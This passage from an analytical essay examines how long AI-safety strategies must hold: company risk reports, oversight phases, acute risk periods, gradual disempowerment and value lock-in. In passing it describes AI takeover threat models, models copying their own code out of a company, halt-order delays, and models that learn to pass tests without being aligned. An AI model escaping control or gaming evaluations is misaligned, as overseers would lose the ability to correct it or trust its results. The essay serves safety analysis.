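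The leaders could also begin by securing only their own positions and later make particular laws permanent. MacAskill suggests that the American founders might have done something similar by accident. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for more than 250 years. If the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the values could last far longer.

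"Very likely" leaves open whether such a regime would last forever. The table compares three regimes. The first has a 5% chance of failing at each stage, spread evenly over the stage's years. The second has a chance of failing that halves at each stage, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%. The third has a constant 5% chance of failing every ten years.

| Time horizon | 5% every ten years | 5% at each stage | Chance halves at each stage |
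|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 70 years | 70% | 86% | 91% |
| 1,000 years | 0.6% | 71% | 90% |
| 1 million years | practically 0 | 43% | 90% |
| 1 billion years | practically 0 | 26% | 90% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 90% |

With a 5% chance of failure at each stage, the regime is certain to fall eventually. Its yearly hazard rate roughly halves from one stage to the next because the stages get longer, but the hazard summed over all years is still infinite. Even so, the regime would have a 1% chance of lasting about 10^28 years, far longer than the stars will shine, so knowing that it must end would give its subjects little comfort.

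If the chance of failure also halves at each stage, the yearly hazard rate drops to a quarter of its previous level. Almost all the danger then comes in the first few decades, so a regime that survives them will probably never fall.

### What evidence could tell the cases apart

Watching a single regime wouldn't help much, because the two improving regimes have similar chances of surviving 70 years, at 86% and 91%. Ruling out a 5% failure rate in the third stage, which lasts 40 years, would require about 60 regimes to all survive it, but there can be only one world government at a time.

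It would be more useful to know whether some danger lies beyond the regime's control. The seventeenth stage lasts about 655,000 years. If a worldwide disaster had a one in a million chance of destroying the regime each year, the regime would have a 48% chance of failing during that stage from this danger alone. Neither of the improving regimes could keep improving unless it found a way to survive the disaster. A constant hazard, however small, makes the sum of the chances of failure infinite.

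For AI systems, records of faults and near misses could provide evidence long before a catastrophe. If engineers keep finding new types of serious fault at a steady rate, the hazard rate probably isn't falling fast enough. If most new faults resemble old ones and repairs stop them from recurring, we have more reason for optimism. Engineers could also run thousands of simulated crises quickly, though these would mainly test for dangers that someone had already imagined. Landry's argument would become much more convincing if experiments showed self-modifying systems producing parts that spread faster than monitors could remove them, even after the monitors were improved.

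For extinction, we would want to know whether dangers end once people have learned to handle them. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging case, since states have had them for about 80 years and the danger remains. Schwitzgebel suggests that if technological civilisations often lasted, we might expect to see signs of some of them. He thinks the most obvious explanation for the absence of such signs is that these civilisations tend to destroy themselves, perhaps with a probability approaching 100% over millennia, though he doesn't commit to this. A reader replied that life may be extremely unlikely to begin. Schwitzgebel conceded that this is hard to evaluate, so we can infer little about our own hazard rate from the lack of signs.

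### Which event comes first

Even a sound argument that something will happen eventually doesn't specify when, or whether something else will prevent it. Suppose that in any year people might secure permanent control of AI, at a rate a, or lose control permanently, at a rate b. Considered separately, each event is certain to happen in the end. But both are absorbing states, so only one of them can happen. If the rates are constant, the chance that people secure control first is

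a/(a + b)

and the average wait for one event or the other is 1/(a + b). With a at 1/200 per year and b at 1/1,000, people have an 83% chance of securing control, and the average wait is 167 years.

| Time horizon | Control secured | Control lost | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| 100 years | 38% | 8% | 55% |
| 1,000 years | 83% | 17% | 0.2% |

At every horizon, secured control is five times as likely as lost control. Probably neither will happen within decades, but one of them almost certainly will within millennia. Halving both rates would double the average wait without changing the odds. Halving only the rate of losing control would raise the chance of eventually securing it to 91%.

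If the rates change over time, the early years can matter far more than their number suggests. Suppose the rate of losing control is 1/100 per year for the first 50 years, instead of 1/1,000, and everything else stays the same. The chance that people ever secure control then drops from 83% to 57%. From the fifty-first year on, if neither outcome has happened, people are again five times as likely to secure control as to lose it, but there is a 35% chance that they have lost it by then.

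## The time horizons that alignment strategies assume

People who work on AI safety mostly plan for the years before anyone has secured control of AI or lost it for good. Their strategies depend on something staying the same during that time, such as the limits of current models or the ability of governments to react, but they often don't specify how long it has to stay the same.

A safeguard may have to work for a much shorter time than the consequences of its failure would last. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had in use in summer 2025. It found a "very low" risk that these models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to later catastrophes. The safeguards had to work for months, but the catastrophes could come much later and be permanent.

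### Reports on current models

Assessments of this kind go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. The claim didn't cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on ai.rud.is, notes that by August Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

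METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the adequacy of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion therefore holds only while the models' capabilities remain limited, and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

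The limits may not last long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

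Suppose a company correctly estimates the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% for the next six months. If the hazard rate stays constant, the risk over five years is 1%. If it doubles every year, the five-year risk is about 7%, and if it doubles every six months, about 64%. The risk in the first six months is the same in all three cases, so even a perfect six-month report is little help in estimating the risk over a horizon ten times longer.

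A horizon ten times shorter, 18 days, would be impractical. The August report covered models up to 15 July and came out about a month later, so its verdict would have expired before anyone outside Anthropic read it. METR's two reviews followed more than three months after 15 July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states its own horizon unusually clearly, giving an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March.

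OpenAI ties some of its safeguards to events instead of dates. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This implies a time horizon of one training run. OpenAI says it is still working towards the standard of a safety case, which is a full, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough.

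OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage, with containment during research, closer monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. Its shortest horizon is 35 seconds, the time in which a central system can stop a job's model output after a halt order. If stopping took ten times as long, a model would have almost six minutes to act. Whether the extra time matters depends on how quickly the model could do something irreversible, such as sending its own code outside the company.

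OpenAI has also committed under EU rules to consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A fixed interval protects less as development speeds up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. At that pace, six months covers as much development as a year did before. The commitment partly allows for this, because OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities.

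Ajeya Cotra, who investigates these risks at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to put a firm limit on the risk of losing control "even over a horizon of months", because AI systems might suddenly begin to improve themselves much faster. If she is right, a company that reports a low risk for the next six months is predicting how its own research will go as well as measuring its models. She also thinks companies' claims are too vague for outsiders to verify, and wants investigators to publish much more of the evidence.

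### Holding out until AI can help

Some people accept that current alignment methods will eventually fail. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) doesn't expect them to work on a superintelligence that has improved itself, but he supports them because they may only have to last until AI is good enough to solve alignment, and "a couple of generations further might do it". He points out that AI with only this kind of alignment has already proved the Riemann hypothesis without causing much harm.

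If the methods had a 95% chance of surviving each new generation of models, they would have a 90% chance of lasting two generations but only a 36% chance of lasting 20. Halberstadt's strategy is therefore reasonable only if the wait is short. It also requires people to recognise a good solution when an AI produces one. This is harder than checking a mathematical proof line by line, because a proposed solution to alignment may rest on assumptions about future systems that nobody can test yet. Halberstadt expects companies to use superficial fixes that seem to work and then fail disastrously in new situations.

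In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) takes a similar view. He considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about later ones. Quoting only half of this view could make him sound like an optimist or a pessimist.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, also assumes that the present situation is temporary. It tells Claude that when its aims conflict, it should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone knowing. Anthropic defines this horizon as a phase rather than a number of years.

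If that phase ended too soon, AI systems would act on their own judgement before anyone could check it. If it lasted ten times longer than necessary, people would go on overruling systems whose judgement had become better than their own, and the overseers would keep enormous power. "Until we can trust it" could mean two years or two hundred, so it would help to know what evidence should end the phase.

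In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. If the danger is growing quickly, his warning is compatible with a company's claim that its current models pose a low risk. He gave no number at the event. If "high" meant 30%, spread evenly over the three years, the risk over the next three or four months would be about 3.5%. If most of the risk came in the third year, the risk over those months would be much lower.

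### Plans for decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, has used the term "acute risk period" for the time in which some group could cause a global catastrophe by building powerful AI. The period ends when nobody can do so any more. One proposal for ending it is for a careful project to build a limited but powerful AI and use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

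Suppose the hazard rate during the acute risk period is 1% per year. Humanity then has a 98% chance of surviving the period if it lasts two years, 82% if it lasts 20 and 14% if it lasts 200, which is a strong case for ending it quickly. But as with the time of perils, the risk has to stay low afterwards, and a ban on dangerous AI that lapsed after 30 years would only postpone the danger. People who propose such a ban often discuss how soon it must start in much more detail than how long it must last.

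The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave his estimate an explicit date. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He got there by multiplying six probabilities:

- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with the relevant capabilities by 2070
- 80% that people have strong incentives to build them
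- 40% that systems which wouldn't seek power in harmful ways are much harder to build than ones that would, though still attractive to use
- 65% that some of the systems seek power in high-impact ways
- 40% that this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity
- 95% that this would be an existential catastrophe

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total estimate to more than 10%. His original figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why such an estimate shouldn't be extended to a longer period by simple arithmetic. If every period of about 50 years carried a separate 5% risk, the risk over 500 years would be about 41%. But only the first of his six probabilities, that the technology will arrive, depends directly on the date. If the technology were certain to arrive and the other five probabilities stayed the same, the total would be 8% whether it arrived in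 2030 or 2500. The other probabilities could change too, since people might learn to align AI or might build riskier systems later. Still, people who agree about the risk by 2070 can disagree enormously about the risk by 2500 if some treat the danger as a single transition and others treat it as a recurring hazard.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can stay in control of, and argue that its largest effects will take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to notice harm, limit it and recover. Their prediction is about the foreseeable future, so it would be unfair to treat it as a claim about centuries.

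Their strategy requires institutions to learn from mistakes at least as fast as AI creates new dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates how hard that could be under the tenfold acceleration described earlier. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

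Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly about how fast people adopt AI, so AI's recent achievements in mathematics don't refute them. A hospital may take ten years to change its procedures however good the software is. But an AI company can use a new model to develop the next one without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools. Their argument is therefore weakest for AI research, the part of the economy where a sudden change would be most dangerous.

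### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues warn about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence. Each decision to replace a person with an AI can make sense to whoever makes it, and the world looks much the same afterward.

Suppose an index of human influence starts at 100 and falls by 3% a year. Compared with the year before, it always looks stable, but it stands at 74 after ten years, 40 after thirty and 5 after a hundred. An alarm that sounds when influence drops by 5% in one year never goes off, while one that sounds when influence is 20% below its starting level goes off in the eighth year. If the loss were ten times faster, both alarms would sound in the first year. A yearly check therefore works best against fast losses, which people would notice anyway.

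*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests how such a decline could become irreversible. Governments whose attention is steered by AI keep moving money and staff from prevention to whatever crisis is most visible. People who could forecast slower dangers leave, and officials hand over more decisions to AI because human judgement seems slow and expensive. Eventually too few people have the skills or standing to challenge the AI, though elections still take place and parliaments still vote on budgets.

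In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With two of the usual remedies, ways to contest AI decisions and rules that reserve attention for important problems, this takes 25 to 35 years. The remedies would therefore look like a success after 20 years but a failure after 40. The model is illustrative, so these dates shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Even within the model, the delay is useful because people could use the extra decade to adopt stronger measures. Sahoo proposes protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must make certain decisions themselves, even if this is slower.

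In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count gradual delegation as an existential catastrophe only if people lose their influence permanently and have no realistic way to get it back. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply in time. In the first decade, a society that could recover its influence within 50 years may look just like one that never will, and people have to decide what to do without knowing which they are in.

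### Strategies for centuries and for ever

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That goal has an unlimited time horizon, but his diplomatic plan covers about a year. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks.

"Always" is a reasonable goal even though no treaty lasts forever, but the time horizon affects what kind of agreement is worth having. A 90% chance of keeping control for ten years requires a hazard rate of no more than about 1 in 95 per year. The limit falls to about 1 in 950 for a century and 1 in 9,500 for a thousand years. Inspections and a promise might be enough for ten years, but an agreement meant to last a thousand would have to survive the collapse of most of the governments that signed it.

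Human control of AI also leaves open which humans have that control. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group could seize power with AI systems that replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup used to need. They propose checking AI systems for secret loyalties, training them to obey the law and making sure that no leader has exclusive access to the most powerful ones. The most dangerous time is probably the few years in which governments hand important jobs to AI, but the safeguards would have to last for as long as AI does those jobs, because otherwise a group could wait for them to lapse.

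The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. In *The Precipice*, Ord makes it the second of three stages for humanity, after reaching safety and before trying to fulfil its potential. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggested in a research agenda that the reflection might take tens of thousands of years.

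On a billion-year horizon, delaying 10,000 years for reflection would sacrifice little, but staying safe for that long is hard. A 90% chance of keeping the world safe and open throughout requires a hazard rate roughly 300 times lower than an ordinary empire's. Any institution that could achieve this would have much of the stability that people fear in a permanent dictatorship. A shorter reflection would be less demanding, and AI might make it possible by helping people think through in decades what would otherwise take millennia.

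MacAskill's "Better Futures" series, published by Forethought, combines a short period for action with a very long one for consequences. His estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century compares what we can predict now with what we will be able to predict in 2100. The usual formula for splitting a variance is

Var(V) = E[Var(V | 2100)] + Var(E[V | 2100])

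where V is the value of the future and "2100" stands for everything people will know by then. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that will remain on average, and the second is how much the forecasts made in 2100 could differ from one another. MacAskill's estimate makes the second term a third of the total. Since he attributes most of the fall to things other than extinction or AI takeover, those other things account for more than a sixth of all the variance.

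This is a large share, but the typical size of our error (the standard deviation) would fall by only 18%. If variance fell by a third in every century, about 98% of it would be gone after a thousand years, and this century would be special only because it came first. MacAskill's case for acting now therefore needs variance to fall unusually fast this century, or this century's fall to be easier to influence than later ones. The estimate doesn't measure influence, since some of the variance could disappear because people discover facts they can't change, such as whether aliens will settle nearby galaxies.

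In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three, and concludes that questions about the very long run have become near-term concerns. A reader who shared Karnofsky's doubt about competition asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would fight and evolve. Even if they did, an intelligence explosion could still determine which institutions took part in that competition.

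Even the case for preventing extinction depends on the time horizon. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years in which Earth stays habitable. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these estimates leave about a 25% chance that the region stays empty. Forethought's essay suggests that someone who considers such civilisations as good as ours might therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less than if no replacement were possible. Over the next thousand years, there would be almost no chance of a replacement, so this reduction wouldn't apply.

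The table gives the horizon of each strategy and the effect of changing it.

| Strategy | What has to stay stable | Horizon | If ten times shorter | If ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company risk reports | Limits of current models | About six months, stated | Verdict expires before publication | New models make the verdict obsolete |
| Documentation for each training run | Containment of one model | One run, inferred | Staff need a new argument several times during a run | One argument covers models nobody has tested |
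| Holding out until AI can help | Current alignment methods | A couple of model generations, loosely stated | Today's models have to solve alignment | The methods probably fail first |
| Oversight first | AI's acceptance of human correction | "This phase", with no date | AI acts on values nobody has checked | Overseers keep their power and their mistakes |
| Ending the acute risk period | The barrier to building dangerous AI | Years to act, then indefinite; mostly inferred | The danger returns | Little changes if the barrier was already permanent |
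| AI as normal technology | Institutions' ability to adapt | Decades, loosely stated | Institutions react too late | The prediction no longer applies |
| Coup safeguards | Division of power over AI | As long as AI does essential jobs, inferred | A patient group waits | Many more leaders have a chance to weaken them |
| Long reflection | Safety and open options | Up to tens of thousands of years, loosely stated | Less time to correct mistakes | Safety is much harder to maintain |

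### Thirty years of one government

Suppose a government uses AI to make itself impossible to remove for 30 years. On a 50-year horizon this is a catastrophe, since people would live under that government for 60% of the time. On a million-year horizon it takes up 0.003% of the time and might seem negligible.

That changes if the government might extend its rule. The table assumes a 1% chance that it uses its 30 years to become permanent.

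| Time horizon | Share of the horizon if it ends after 30 years | Expected years of rule with a 1% chance of permanence | Share of those years due to that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 60% | 30.2 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 years | 3% | 40 | 24% |
| 10,000 years | 0.3% | 130 | 77% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.003% | about 10,000 | 99.7% |

People who care about the next 50 years should mainly ask how bad the government's 30 years in power would be. On a million-year horizon, almost all that matters is whether the government could make its rule permanent. Even a 1 in 33,000 chance of that would double its expected years in power. Both groups have good reason to prevent the takeover, but they would disagree about what to do if it happened. People with the 50-year horizon might accept a deal that made the government less cruel in exchange for a longer term, while people with the million-year horizon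 should usually refuse it.

Calling the 30 years "negligible" can be misleading. A longer time horizon makes them a smaller share of history, but the people who suffer under the government suffer just as much.

Power held only briefly can also do permanent damage. MacAskill recounts that a papal crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, lasted from 1209 to 1229 and killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe, and nobody has undone that result since.

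A government that entrenched itself during a rapid change in AI may well try to stay in power. MacAskill points out that surveillance introduced to stop new weapons would also protect the people in charge, and that longer lives would give them more to gain from keeping their positions. The lock-in escape velocity described earlier could begin this way. A government with a fixed end date, independent courts and an army that wasn't entirely automated would be much less worrying than one that only promised to leave.

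### Good values, written down too early

Giving AI good values and protecting them from tampering is probably sensible over a few decades, because criminals, dictators and careless developers might otherwise change those values for the worse. But today's best values may contain mistakes, and over centuries the same protection would preserve those mistakes too. If people in 1700 had built machines that enforced their morals forever, many of those machines would still be enforcing slavery today.

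Suppose the values people could write into AI today contain a mistake that wastes a tenth of each year's value. If the values are permanent, the waste never ends. If people can revise the values, they correct the mistake after a century, but there is a 5% chance that someone corrupts the values at the start and destroys everything of value from then on. The table shows the expected loss in years' worth of value.

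| Time horizon | Loss with permanent values | Loss with revisable values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 years | 10 | 14.5 |
| 190 years | 19 | 19 |
| 1,000 years | 100 | 60 |
| 10,000 years | 1,000 | 510 |

Permanent values are better on any horizon shorter than 190 years, and revisable ones are better on longer horizons. If people needed a thousand years to find the mistake instead of a hundred, revisable values would become better only after 1,900 years. If the chance of corruption were 15%, they would never become better, because corruption would do more harm on average than the mistake. So the possibility that the values are wrong isn't enough to justify keeping them open to change; one also has to show that the people who change them are likely enough to improve them.

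Protecting the values only while the danger is greatest may be better than either option. Suppose people lock the values for 50 years, until the danger of corruption has passed, and then take a century to find the mistake. The total loss is 15 years' worth of value, however long the future lasts. Anthropic prioritizes oversight during the present phase for similar reasons, though it is protecting people's ability to correct Claude rather than the values themselves.

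The American constitution of 1787 gave one protected mistake an expiry date. It stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any amendment to that clause until then. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. Slavery itself had no expiry date, and it took a civil war to end it. An expiry date is useful only if those in power respect it when it arrives, and an AI system that enforced the original rule perfectly might do so more reliably than a government. But whoever wrote the rule would have to choose the right date in advance.

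Sahoo worries that people may lose the ability to make such corrections. By 2050, systems built around the values of 2026 could be working against what people want by then, and the institutions that might have objected could have withered. If that happened in the example above, people would never find the mistake that would otherwise take a century to find, and revisable values would be no better than permanent ones.

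### The case for each kind of horizon

The best argument for short horizons is that people can find out whether they were right. A team that makes a prediction every month gets 120 results in ten years, compared with one result from a single ten-year prediction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes the point that nobody can claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it. OpenAI measures it with fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour, none of which can be done today on an AI system that will exist in 2100.

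Predictions also tend to become less accurate the further they extend into the future, as Tetlock's study of political experts showed, so someone who designs a policy for the year 3000 may be guessing. A safeguard that works for five years gives the next group of people five more years of evidence.

But feedback can also mislead. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether a company has aligned its models or merely taught them to do well on the tests. A method can also pass every test because the models are still too weak to cause a disaster. That weakness was METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low in July. More monthly results of that kind would add little confidence about stronger models.

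Irreversibility is the best argument for long horizons, because an analysis with a short horizon leaves out any part of a permanent loss that falls after the horizon ends. Suppose one policy carries a 10% chance of a setback that lasts ten years, and another carries a 2% chance of a permanent loss. Over the next ten years, the expected loss is one year under the first policy and a fifth of a year under the second, so the second looks five times better. Over 50 years, the expected losses are equal. Over a thousand years, the expected loss is still one year under the first policy but 20 years under the second.

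Feedback can't solve this problem, because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that permanently ends their influence. Anthropic's August report separately assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the internal use of its models, which makes it easier to apply different standards to them. A short horizon and a quick test may be adequate for a fault that engineers can repair in a week. An AI system that copied itself beyond anyone's control would require a much longer horizon, even if it did little damage in the first month.

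Considering a long horizon can also show that people have to act early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some problems can't wait for superintelligent help, because the chance to solve them will have passed before it arrives. For example, rival countries might sign an agreement to share power after AGI while none of them knows which will be ahead, but the eventual winner would have little reason to sign it afterwards.
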